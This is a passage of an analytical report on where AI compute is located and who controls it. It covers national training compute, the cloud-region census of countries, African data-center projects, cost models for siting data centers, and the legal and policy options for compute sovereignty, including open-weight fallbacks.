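The government could threaten to restrict chip exports, but chips are the country's largest export, so restrictions would hurt South Korea first. Customers would also help Micron expand. The United States has leverage too, because Korean memory factories depend on American technology. That dependence is why the US ban on HBM sales to China in December 2024 applied to SK hynix and Samsung.

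Korea could benefit more from the memory it makes by designing its own processors. The Korean startup FuriosaAI, which works with Upstage, sells an inference chip that combines a processor made by TSMC with HBM from SK hynix. The chip's rated 8-bit speed is about a quarter of an H100's. Samsung can also make advanced processors, but Korean designers would still need to persuade developers to switch from Nvidia's software.

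### How much compute a near-frontier model needs

About 1,200 H100e and ten weeks were enough for SK Telecom to do the main training of A.X K2, a large, useful open-weight model. They were not enough for a frontier model, since A.X K2 scored 35 when Motif 3 scored 47. Motif's total compute is unknown. If it trained on only 768 B200s for the first half of 2026, at the same speed as SK Telecom, it used at most about 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the estimate for GPT-5. That much compute is plausible for a model some months behind the leaders, since DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

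These figures leave out failed runs, small experiments, and the compute that DeepSeek, Nvidia and others used to produce the designs, data and models that Korean teams reused. A country that had to develop all this itself, or that wanted to overtake the leaders instead of following them, would need far more compute.

Serving the model also takes more chips than training it did. At 8 bits per parameter, A.X K2's weights alone fill the memory of about five H200s. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used roughly 850,000 H100e for inference to serve around a billion people. At that rate, serving 30 million Korean users would take about 25,000 H100e, which is half of what the government has secured and some 20 times what SK Telecom used to train A.X K2.

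## Countries that host no large AI compute

At the end of 2024, nine large cloud companies rented out AI chips in about 33 countries, which left more than 150 without this kind of compute. Many of those countries still have some GPUs in universities, companies or small local clouds. In Africa, the best-documented AI site is in Cape Town and has just over 2,000 GPUs, while a much larger project in Kenya has stalled. People without local compute can rent it abroad or download open-weight models, and for most purposes this works about as well as using local compute and often costs less. The main risk is that a foreign government or company could cut off access to the rented chips.

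### The first Oxford census

In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins made the first count of the countries where developers can rent AI chips. They covered six cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. Each company divides its cloud into regions, and customers must choose a region when they rent a chip. In October 2023, the researchers used the companies' websites and customer menus to list every region and check which Nvidia chips it offered.

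They found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries had GPUs. China had 27 and the United States had 22, so the two together had almost as many as all other countries combined. The researchers then sorted the world into three groups:

| Group | Best chips for rent | Countries in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 (2020) or H100 (2023), suited to training | 17, including the US, China, India, France and South Korea |
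| Compute South | V100 (2017), suited mainly to inference | 13, including Brazil, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Taiwan |
| Compute Desert | None | All others, including Kenya, Norway and the UAE |

The H100 was still rare. Eight American regions and one Dutch region offered it.

The census didn't record how many chips each region had, so a region with 50 GPUs counted the same as one with 50,000. This is how China could have more GPU regions than the United States with only about a seventh as much compute. The researchers asked ten experts, some of them at cloud companies, but none would or could give numbers. They generally agreed that American regions probably had more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere.

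The census also left out Google's TPUs and other custom chips, private clusters such as Meta's, government supercomputers and smaller cloud companies. Finland was therefore in the Compute Desert even though it hosts LUMI, a public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs. Taiwan was in the Compute South, although its factories make most of the world's AI chips.

Despite their names, the groups only roughly divide rich countries from poor ones. India was in the Compute North and Switzerland in the Compute South. All low-income countries were in the Desert, but so were Norway, Belgium and the UAE.

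Which chips count as training chips rather than inference chips also changes over time. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s in 2020, and by late 2026 even the A100 was far behind the newest chips. A country's position can also change quickly. Malaysia had only one GPU region in the census, with V100s, and within two years it was importing tens of thousands of Nvidia chips.

### Why reports say 32 or 33 countries

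Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, repeated the count and added three European companies, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud, for a total of nine companies with about 70% of the world market. At the end of 2024, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, these companies had 225 cloud regions, of which 132, in 33 countries, had AI chips. In 24 countries the chips were suitable for training, and in the other nine only for inference. The study also found that the data centers' owners and the chips' designers were mostly American companies.

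South Africa was the only African country on the list and Brazil the only South American one. Argentina, Chile and Peru had each hosted a cloud region with V100s in 2023. Cloud companies may have retired these chips, or the researchers may have stopped counting them as AI chips. V100s were already old, so the three countries lost little in either case.

The New York Times reported 32 countries instead of 33 in a 2025 article that the NZ Herald republished. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* repeats the figure of 32. The two counts almost certainly come from the same data, because the article's totals for American, Chinese and European companies (87, 39 and 6) also add up to 132 regions.

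The most likely explanation for the difference is that the first census listed Hong Kong separately from mainland China. Combining them would reduce the count from 33 countries to 32. The follow-up study counts 26 regions in the United States and 22 in China, or 48 in total, while Zero Hedge's *Visualizing The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which uses the same data, gives the two countries 50. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs* labels the Chinese entry "China/ Hong Kong", so the two extra regions are probably in Hong Kong. This explanation is an inference, however, and Voronoi still gives 33 countries. Combining Hong Kong with mainland China also doesn't explain why Deloitte attributes a figure of 34 to the Oxford researchers.

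The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has since automated the method. Its software queries seven cloud companies' systems to find which chips they offer in each availability zone, a subdivision of a cloud region. It includes TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and has a middle category for chips that can fine-tune a model (train a finished model further on new data) but aren't suited to training one from scratch. The V100 is in this category, so "inference only" slightly understated what the chips in the Compute South can do.

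The OECD's data leave out Huawei for now, so a country where only Huawei rents out GPUs would appear to have none. A count of countries based on these data is therefore not directly comparable with the earlier count of 33. The OECD also has no chip counts, because cloud companies don't disclose them.

### What "no AI compute" means

The 2025 study counted a country as having no AI compute if none of the nine companies offered an AI chip in a public cloud region there. Such a country could still have many ordinary data centers. allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026) counts 19 in Kenya, 11 in Tanzania and about 259 in all of Africa. That is around 2% of the world's data centers, but Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) puts Africa's share of capacity at 0.6%, so the average African data center is smaller than the world average.

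A country in the Desert can still have some GPUs. In Argentina, the National University of Córdoba runs aging AI chips in a converted room that the NZ Herald article describes as one of the country's most advanced AI computing centers. The count also misses larger sites that belong to companies other than the nine it covers, including the most important new site in Africa.

### What Africa had by late 2026

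South Africa had three of the big companies' cloud regions in October 2023, one of them with GPUs. Most of the newer African projects come from other companies:

| Project | Plan | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cassava, Cape Town | First of five AI sites | More than 2,000 GPUs, at full capacity |
| Cassava, Johannesburg | 20 MW | Proposed |
| Vodafone and Cassava, Egypt | $1 billion data-center project | GPU rental service launched in September |
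| Microsoft and G42, Kenya | 100 MW, rising to 1 GW | Stalled |
| Nexus AI Factory, Morocco | 500 MW | Planned |

Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, runs networks and data centers across Africa. It planned to open its first AI site in the summer of 2025. In November 2026, a Cassava executive still called the Cape Town launch recent (Tredger 2026, *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions*), so the site may have opened late or expanded since.

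If each of the site's 2,000 GPUs is equivalent to 1–2.5 H100s, the site has 2,000–5,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), at most 0.6% of New Carlisle's capacity. That is still more than the 1,200 H100e that SK Telecom used to train A.X K2. An African developer with the whole site to itself could do a similar training run in ten weeks or less, but many customers share the chips.

Cassava's wider plan is for 12,000 GPUs in five countries at a cost of $720 million (*Masiyiwa's Cassava taps Silicon Valley's Graphiant to secure African networks*, 2026), or $60,000 per GPU. The company hopes to have 40,000 GPUs by 2030, which would need more than 100 megawatts (Bannier, *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs*, 2026) and cost $2.4 billion at the same price. It is reportedly trying to raise up to $1 billion from American and Middle Eastern investors (Popa, *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips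 for African AI*, 2026), which would pay for about 17,000 GPUs at that price.

An executive at a Cassava company told Bannier that its AI sites had filled up sooner than expected. This is better evidence of demand than the earlier interest from 3,000 startups, because these customers are paying. But it doesn't show that there would be enough users for 40,000 GPUs. India has far more chips than Cape Town, and most of India's were idle in early 2026.

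Cassava and Vodafone rent GPUs to government bodies and businesses in Egypt, according to *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory* (Whitehead, 2026). The Moroccan project, near Casablanca, is planned to be much bigger, but *NVIDIA Confirms Morocco in Two African AI Compute Projects* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a site and an initial budget, not a working data center.

### Why the Kenyan project stalled

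Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a data center in Kenya in May 2024, during President William Ruto's visit to Washington. It was to cost $1 billion, run on geothermal power at Olkaria and house Microsoft's first cloud region for East Africa. Two years later, Ruto said that Kenya would have to "switch off half the country" to power it, according to Tom's Hardware.

Ruto was talking about the project's final size. Kenya produces around 3,000 megawatts and uses about 2,400 at peak, so 1 gigawatt would be roughly 40% of peak demand. The first phase needed only 100 megawatts, or 4%. A shortage of electricity explains why Kenya couldn't promise the full gigawatt, but it doesn't explain as well why the first phase failed to start.

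A dispute over financial risk probably mattered more. At a technology conference in Kenya, Sandy Okoth of the government's investment agency called it the main obstacle, according to allAfrica. G42 reportedly wanted state guarantees for the whole expansion, which Okoth said would have left taxpayers liable. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft wanted guaranteed annual payments for capacity. India has promised to buy five years of computing time on 10,000 GPUs, but such a promise is much riskier for a country with a smaller budget and fewer local AI companies.

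The $1 billion was also too little for a large AI site. It would pay for about 26 megawatts at New Carlisle's cost per megawatt, which includes chips. Either much of the first phase was meant for ordinary servers, or the partners expected to spend far more later.

Microsoft's planned $1 billion data center in Kenya was unlikely to go ahead, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* in May 2026. The Mount Kenya Times reported that the government was still trying to revive it. In September, *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) called it Microsoft's most stalled African project.

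### Cost and delay

For now, renting compute abroad is usually cheaper than renting it locally, although a common argument for local compute is that renting abroad is expensive. In May 2026, an H100 cost $13.55 an hour to rent in Africa and $7.32 on average worldwide, according to allAfrica. Any charges for moving data would be extra.

The price analyst who supplied these figures attributed high African prices to scarce chips and high energy costs. Scarcity is probably the main reason. A GPU that draws 1.2 kilowatts uses about 36 cents' worth of electricity an hour even at a high price of 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the price difference is more than $6 an hour. New sites could therefore lower African prices considerably, even without cheaper power.

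The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* calls compute "highly tradable across borders" and advises governments to weigh the costs and benefits before promoting local data centers. But poor countries buy very little compute from abroad. According to the report, high-income countries bought 84% of American cloud exports in 2023, lower-middle-income countries bought 2% and low-income countries bought almost none. Countries without data centers would import a lot of compute if distance were the only obstacle. This suggests that customers there lack money, skills or reliable internet connections, which a local data center wouldn't necessarily change.

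People can still use finished AI products without local chips. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026) reports that people in nearly 150 countries use AI, several times the number in the Oxford count. However, Africa Confidential reports that only 5% of African businesses say they have the affordable AI they need.

Using a server in Europe that is 10,000 kilometers away by cable adds a delay of about a tenth of a second per round trip. This hardly affects chatbots, but it matters for live speech translation or controlling a robot.

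A data center elsewhere in Africa doesn't always solve this problem. Nairobi is about 4,100 kilometers from Cassava's main site in Cape Town and 3,600 from Dubai, so a Kenyan company might get faster answers from the Gulf.

Slow connections cause more trouble for developers who have to move a lot of data. Qhala, a Kenyan startup, was building a language model for African languages on chips it rented abroad. Its employees did much of their work in the morning, while most American programmers were asleep, because data transfers were faster then. Better cables would also speed up these transfers, and everyone else in the country could use them.

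### Research

Nicolás Wolovick, who runs the computing center in Córdoba, says that top students regularly leave for the United States or Europe for access to GPUs. Preventing this loss doesn't require putting the chips in Argentina. Experts told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that developers elsewhere could usually send training jobs to American regions without significantly reducing performance.

The UAE had no GPU regions in the October 2023 census, but a month earlier its Technology Innovation Institute had released Falcon 180B, which it trained on up to 4,096 GPUs rented from Amazon. The institute had money from Abu Dhabi, which Wolovick's university lacks. A research grant for renting chips abroad would help Wolovick's students sooner than a new national data center would.

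Open-weight models reduce the need for compute further. A university can run a model as large as SK Telecom's A.X K2 on a single server with eight Nvidia H200s. Students can test such a model, study how it works and adapt smaller ones to local languages, but they can't learn to manage thousands of chips on one server. Sensitive data such as patient records may also have to stay in the country. These are good reasons to have some local compute, but they don't require a giant site.

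### Legal authority and bargaining power

Lehdonvirta and colleagues focus mainly on what hosting compute lets a government regulate. They argue that a state can enforce its laws most easily on hardware inside its borders. A Compute North country could require developers to pass an audit before they train a model there. A Compute South country could decide which systems may run on local chips. A poor country in the Compute Desert has few ways to do either.

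The power a country gains by hosting compute is limited if customers can easily go elsewhere. A developer who dislikes Brazil's rules can rent chips in another country and sell the finished model to Brazilians over the internet. The EU can regulate such companies because they want access to its large market, but most countries that host no large AI compute can't count on that. Foreign law can also apply to data stored locally. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American law enforcement demand data from US companies wherever they store it, so a government that wants to keep sensitive records out of reach would need a local operator as well as a local data center.

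Lehdonvirta told The New York Times that countries with compute could gain the kind of influence oil producers have had. This may be true of the United States, which can withhold chips, but it is much less true of countries that only host them. Malaysia has far more AI chips than any African country, but it told its data centers to comply with the American rule of November 2026.

The same rule is the best argument against relying entirely on rented compute, because the US government could limit other countries' rentals as it limited China's. A few months after Ruto's visit, it left Kenya off a list of countries with open access to chips.

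Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country uses several suppliers and can switch between them. Lacina Koné, who heads the intergovernmental group Smart Africa, has said "Africa will strike a deal with whoever can give access to GPUs". In 2025, African officials were discussing Huawei chips for existing data centers. Huawei could realistically supply a small country, since 5,000 chips would be only about 0.3% of Huawei's planned output for 2026.

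Countries can also download open-weight models and run them on local chips in case foreign services become unavailable. Cassava Technologies already serves Nvidia's Nemotron models from chips in Africa, according to its *Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption*. 2,000 H100e would serve about 2.4 million people with as much compute per user as OpenAI had for inference at the end of 2025. That wouldn't be enough for all of Kenya, but it could keep AI running in hospitals, government offices and universities. At Cassava's $60,000 per GPU, 2,000 chips would cost about $120 million, plus electricity and staff.

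## What decides where data centers are built, and who controls them

Companies tend to build AI data centers where they can get chips running quickly, raise money cheaply and trust the government. Cheap electricity matters less than many governments assume. Two economic models from mid-2026 support this view in different ways. A data center's location only partly determines who controls it, because the company that runs it, the chips inside and the AI model on those chips can each fall under a different government's laws.

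### Why a year's delay costs more than expensive electricity

Phillips-Robins, Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil built a financial model for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The model estimates how much a new 100-megawatt AI data center would be worth to a large cloud company in each of ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States.

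The valuation takes into account the cost of chips, buildings and power equipment; running costs such as electricity and staff; taxes; the time until the first chips run; and income from renting out the chips. The company fills the site with Nvidia GB200s, rents them out at first for $10 an hour, keeps them busy 70% of the time and replaces them every four years. The site's value is its cash flow over 12 years plus the business's estimated worth after that, both discounted by about 6% a year. For a US site, this is roughly $10 billion.

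The table gives the loss in value from several changes to the US site:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, of which the buyer pays 60% | $172 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

A year's delay costs only $543 million, even though a working site earns nearly $200 million a month at first. The delay also postpones most of the spending, since the chips usually arrive near the end of construction, so the whole $10 billion comes a year later. At a discount rate of 6%, that reduces its present value by about $570 million, close to the model's figure. A company that needs the chips to train its next AI model could lose much more, because its competitors would pull ahead.

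The price of electricity matters less because power costs under 5% of the US site's revenue in the model. A company would therefore do better to pay double for power than to wait a year for it.

The UAE ranks first, with a value 3.5% above that of the second-ranked United States. Finland, Canada and India come next, and Germany is last. The order largely follows construction speed. The time from approval to the first running chips is typically about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany.

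Small changes can reorder the top of the ranking. If US projects took a year longer and nothing else changed, the US value would fall by about 5.5%, enough to move the country from second to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. The ranking also doesn't account for the war with Iran. A six-month delay and higher shipping and insurance costs would put the UAE 1.7% behind the United States, and a longer war would drop it to sixth.

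American projects are fast partly because many don't wait for a grid connection. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that a US site takes 30 months if it waits for one and 18 if it starts on its own gas turbines. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, got its turbine permit 11 days after applying. This advantage may shrink, because GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, is sold out through 2028. Turbines also pollute and usually produce more expensive power, so most companies want to switch to the grid eventually.

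The construction times are the weakest part of the model. The estimate for the United States starts with averages from 20 large projects and adds about five months to allow for longer waits in future. The estimate for India's grid is based mainly on two projects by the same operator. The differences between the fastest and slowest countries are probably real, but the two-month gap between the UAE and the United States is too small to rely on.

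The model also assumes that a site earns the same income everywhere. In January 2026, big cloud companies charged 23% more to rent comparable chips in South Korea than in the other countries. A 5% rise in income increases a site's value by about 8.5%, so a lasting 23% premium would roughly make up for South Korea's extra 16 months of construction.

### Why cheap electricity rarely attracts AI data centers

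A poor country with cheap hydropower could in principle sell compute to the rest of the world, much as Norway does. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), written for the World Bank, tests this idea with a trade model of 85 countries. Each country's cost of producing compute depends on hardware, electricity and the data center itself. Selling compute abroad adds two costs. The model treats network delay as a loss of part of the product on the way to the buyer, and it adds a surcharge when the buyer doesn't trust the seller's government.

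Hardware makes up roughly 90% of the cost of compute, and its price is about the same everywhere. The cost of producing compute therefore differs by only 12–20% between countries.

Suppose a chip, with its share of the server and network, costs $40,000 and runs for four years, or about 35,000 hours. That is $1.14 an hour. The chip and its cooling draw 1.25 kilowatts, which costs 10 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The building and staff add 5 cents an hour.

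| Cost per chip-hour | Ordinary electricity | Half-price electricity | Half-price electricity, expensive capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $1.14 | $1.14 | $1.14 |
| Electricity | $0.10 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Building and staff | $0.05 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Extra financing | – | – | $0.29 |
| Total | $1.29 | $1.24 | $1.53 |

Halving the price of electricity reduces the total by 4%, and free electricity would reduce it by 8%. The 29 cents for financing is Lokshin's estimate for a local company in a developing country that pays ten percentage points more for capital than a big Western cloud company. That is about four times the difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers. In the example, this financing cost makes the country with cheap power 19% more expensive than the one with ordinary power.

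Kyrgyzstan has the lowest production costs of the 85 countries ranked, but it has only 5 megawatts of data-center capacity and almost no foreign investment in data centers. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most such investment in the developing world, though their costs rank in the middle.

When Lokshin adds the surcharge for distrust, low-cost developing countries lose nearly all their potential sales to rich countries. This result is less certain than the one about hardware because distrust, unlike electricity, has no market price, and the outcome depends on how large a surcharge the model uses. Trust also varies from buyer to buyer. Malaysia found many Chinese customers because US rules made the best chips hard for them to get at home.

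In both models, local costs have little effect because everyone pays about the same for chips. The models differ mainly in what they hold constant. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy assume that a rich cloud company pays for the site out of its own profits, with the same cost of capital in all ten countries, so the biggest remaining difference is construction time. Lokshin lets financing and trust vary and finds that they matter more than electricity. Together, the models suggest that credibility determines which countries a company considers, and speed helps it choose among them.

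Both results depend on hardware being expensive. If hardware costs in the example fell by half, electricity's share of the total cost would rise from 8% to 14%, and cheap power would matter more. The models are also less useful for projects that governments build for political reasons as well as profit, such as those of the Gulf states.

A country where capital is expensive can invite Microsoft or Amazon to build data centers with their own money, but then a foreign company owns them.

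### Whose territory, whose company and whose chips

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, who counted the countries with AI chips in public clouds, distinguish three levels of "compute sovereignty": whose territory a data center is on, which country's company owns it, and which country's company designed its chips. The first two match hosting and owning. The third matters because a country can still depend on foreign chip designers when a local company owns the data center and everything in it.

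A country's position can change a lot depending on whether sovereignty is judged by where data centers are, who owns them or who makes their chips. If sovereignty requires both domestic data centers and a domestic cloud company, only the United States, China and a few European countries qualify, according to ITPro. Requiring domestic chips as well would rule out the European countries. But the count leaves out smaller data center owners such as Mistral in France and Yotta in India.

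*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains that international law lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its own companies do abroad. Several governments can therefore claim authority over the same data center. The powers below are typical, but details depend on national law.

| Government | What it can compel | What it can inspect | What it can cut off |
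|---|---|---|---|
| Host country | Taxes, compliance with local law, access for the police | The building, the servers and local records | Electricity, network links and the operating permit |
| Operator's home country | Handing over data, refusing certain customers | The parent company's records | The company's services, staff and software |
| Chip designer's home country | Conditions for buying chips | Reports that a license requires | New chips, and possibly spare parts and updates |

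If a German hospital stores patient records in an American cloud company's Frankfurt data center, German officials can enter the building and fine the company. But the US CLOUD Act lets American law enforcement order the company to produce the records. theCUBE Research, a technology analysis firm, calls the choice of a Frankfurt cloud region "a geographic preference" and not a legal firewall. If German law forbids the transfer, the company has to break one country's law or the other's. The outcome then depends on any agreements between the two governments, their power to enforce their laws and the company's willingness to cooperate.

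A chip designer's home government has the least control over data centers that are already running. In Malaysia and the UAE, for example, the US government can withhold new chips but can't switch off the ones already delivered.

The three levels leave out which country controls the model, and this mattered in June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on June 12 that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate them from American users at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone.

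Customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time. Fable returned internationally on July 1 with tighter safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions and certain trusted partners. A European business that depended on Fable and owned a data center could have kept its chips running, but it would still have lost access to the model.

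### How much compute falls under American law

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how often foreign companies run data centers outside the United States. They searched for projects in 193 countries, first by asking an AI search tool about "sovereign compute projects", and checked the results by hand. By the third quarter of 2024 they had found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion.

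For each project, the researchers looked for the operator, meaning a company that runs the site or provides cloud services from it. Chip counts are public for few projects, so they used investment as a rough substitute for compute.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
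| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The projects known to be run by American companies make up less than a fifth of the total but almost half of its value, because they are much larger on average. Some projects have unknown operators, so the American share of investment could be anywhere from 48%, if none of those operators are American, to 84%, if all of them are. If the unknown operators resemble the known ones, the share is about 75%.

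The search question probably also turned up too many government-backed projects relative to commercial ones, which would make the American share look too small. The thin data on China would have the opposite effect. Planned projects count as much as finished ones, and the data end before most of the Gulf, French and Indian plans of 2025 and 2026. The study is good evidence that foreign operators are common, but the 48% figure could easily be far off.

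Richardson and colleagues also estimate how much of the world's compute the US government has some legal claim to. They add the 54% of capacity that is in the United States to the American-run part of the rest:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76, or 76%

The 54% describes large data centers of all kinds. For AI, Epoch AI's import data give a better starting point, with 72% of compute in the United States, 10% in China and 18% elsewhere. Suppose that American companies run none of the AI compute in China and 56% of it in other countries:

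0.72 + 0.18 × 0.56 = 0.82, or 82%

A legal claim does not guarantee control, because a host government can resist it and a company can challenge it in court. But no other government has anything close to this reach. In the sample, the only identified operators were American in 26 countries and Chinese in eight.

### Does a domestic data center make a country independent?

Governments often justify national data centers by saying that they make the country less dependent on others. The argument needs four premises:

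1. Losing access to AI would seriously harm the country.
2. A foreign government or company could cut off that access.
3. A data center at home would keep working after a cutoff.
4. Nothing cheaper would protect the country as well.

The case that this harm will happen is stronger than the case that it is already happening in 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski worry most about cyberattacks, because a country without the best models could face attackers who have them. But they also say most successful break-ins still result from basic security failures, such as missing updates. Much defensive work, including sorting through logs and reviewing code, doesn't need the best models. However, companies become more dependent on AI as they build it into everyday work. When Anthropic withdrew its models in June, some businesses had to stop in the middle of tasks.

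That episode also showed that a cutoff is possible, since the order went ahead despite the commercial damage. Cutoffs may be rare and short, because American developers earn so much abroad, and Fable was back in less than three weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. That persuaded Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Access can also fail without hostile intent, because a cloud company may have to ration compute if several governments need it in the same emergency.

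The weakest premise is that a domestic data center would keep working, since it might not if an American company runs it or if its main service is an American model. In the sample of 775 projects, known domestic operators accounted for only 11% of investment. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI programs from the Center for a New American Security, in which about 70% of projects had a foreign partner, usually an American one. The center's researchers concluded that countries building national data centers to escape American clouds mostly move their dependence to another part of the same supply chain.

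Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, all American companies, also sell products designed for governments with these worries. These products can give a country more control over where its data are and how it uses a model. But Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concludes that buyers "will remain structurally dependent" on the sellers for the long term, as quoted by CIO Dive. Buying from a smaller company elsewhere often doesn't end the dependence, because few such products are fully domestic, according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*. Most still use Nvidia chips, an American cloud partner or a foreign model.

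Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy accept that foreign ownership limits a host's control but think hosting is still valuable. A government can tax a data center, inspect it and require its owner to work with local companies. It can also bargain harder with a company that has spent billions in the country than with one that serves it from abroad. This influence is a good reason to want data centers, but the government still depends on the foreign company.

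They go further and argue that even a few percent of the world's compute could give a country power, as oil does for OPEC members, if the country could credibly threaten to turn it off. Most host countries can't easily make that threat, because the chips belong to someone else and a shutdown would also cut off local users and discourage future investors.

A data center would keep running through a dispute with the US government if it had a local operator, chips it had already paid for and a model that nobody could withdraw. It would slowly become outdated, since companies commonly replace chips after about four years, but the host government would have time to find other suppliers. The site wouldn't have to be large if it supported only essential services.

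Whether a country should pay even for this depends on what else it could do with the money. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than sovereignty. For example, a hospital that waits three years for a national system goes without better service during that time to avoid a cutoff that may never happen.

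### Pooled capacity, guaranteed access and open-weight models

Several countries could share the cost of a large site. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes this as a minimal fallback that would provide enough shared compute to make dependence on the United States and China reversible, without trying to reproduce their whole industries. Sharing works best when the members need the capacity at different times. If five countries each pay for a fifth of a site with 100,000 chips, one of them can use 60,000 during a crisis of its own, but each gets only 20,000 if a cyberattack hits all five at once. In practice, the country that hosts the site also has the final say, so the others would depend on a neighbor instead of the United States.

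Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggest a different kind of pooling, in which the United States leads a loose coalition of democracies that build data centers in one another's countries. This would help if a war disrupted one region or the United States ran short of power, but it would do little if Washington ordered a cutoff, because the coalition would still rely on American chips and companies. ICLE, a law and economics research center, nonetheless recommends that Europe strengthen its position within the American-led system instead of excluding suppliers by nationality. ICLE would focus on faster permits, more power and deeper capital markets, which fits the finding that delays are costly.

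A country could instead negotiate guaranteed access to compute or models abroad. This is probably the cheapest of the three options, and the only one that could keep the best American models available. The US government showed it was willing to treat some users differently when it exempted trusted partners in June 2026. A government could try to secure that status in advance, perhaps with a promise of notice before it loses access.

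The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) proposes a framework for keeping sensitive data in "digital embassies", which are systems a country keeps in a foreign data center under its own legal protection. Estonia already stores backup copies of government databases in Luxembourg this way. The arrangement suits a small country with a friendly neighbor, but the host still controls the electricity and physical access. A guarantee from the United States would be similarly weak, because a country has no quick way to enforce it. The United States could also ask for something in return, as it did when the UAE agreed to limit its ties with China.

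Open-weight models protect a country against losing a model better than either of these options, because no government can remotely delete a copy already on a local computer. The country still needs chips to run the model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a small state could run such models for its government and essential services for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, at most about 1% of the cost of a 1-gigawatt data center.

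The main disadvantage of relying on an open model is lower quality, especially in security work. In the British and American tests of July 2026, Kimi K3 tried 41 times to exploit browser flaws and never ran code of its choosing on the target. The best closed models did so in about 20 attempts. A defender who relies on an open model may therefore miss weaknesses that a better-equipped attacker can find. Attackers can also download the same open models and remove their safeguards.

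New open models may also become harder to get. The best ones are Chinese, and the Chinese government could tell companies to stop publishing them. In July 2026, technology companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Mistral protested after reports that the US government was considering restricting Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own lawful copies of open models and the means to run them, rather than rely on download sites staying open.

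They recommend combining these measures. A small country could use the best foreign models under an access agreement in normal times and keep an open-weight model on local chips for emergencies. It would need staff who can test the backup and switch to it quickly. It would also have to replace the backup regularly, because a model stored in 2026 would be far behind by 2030.
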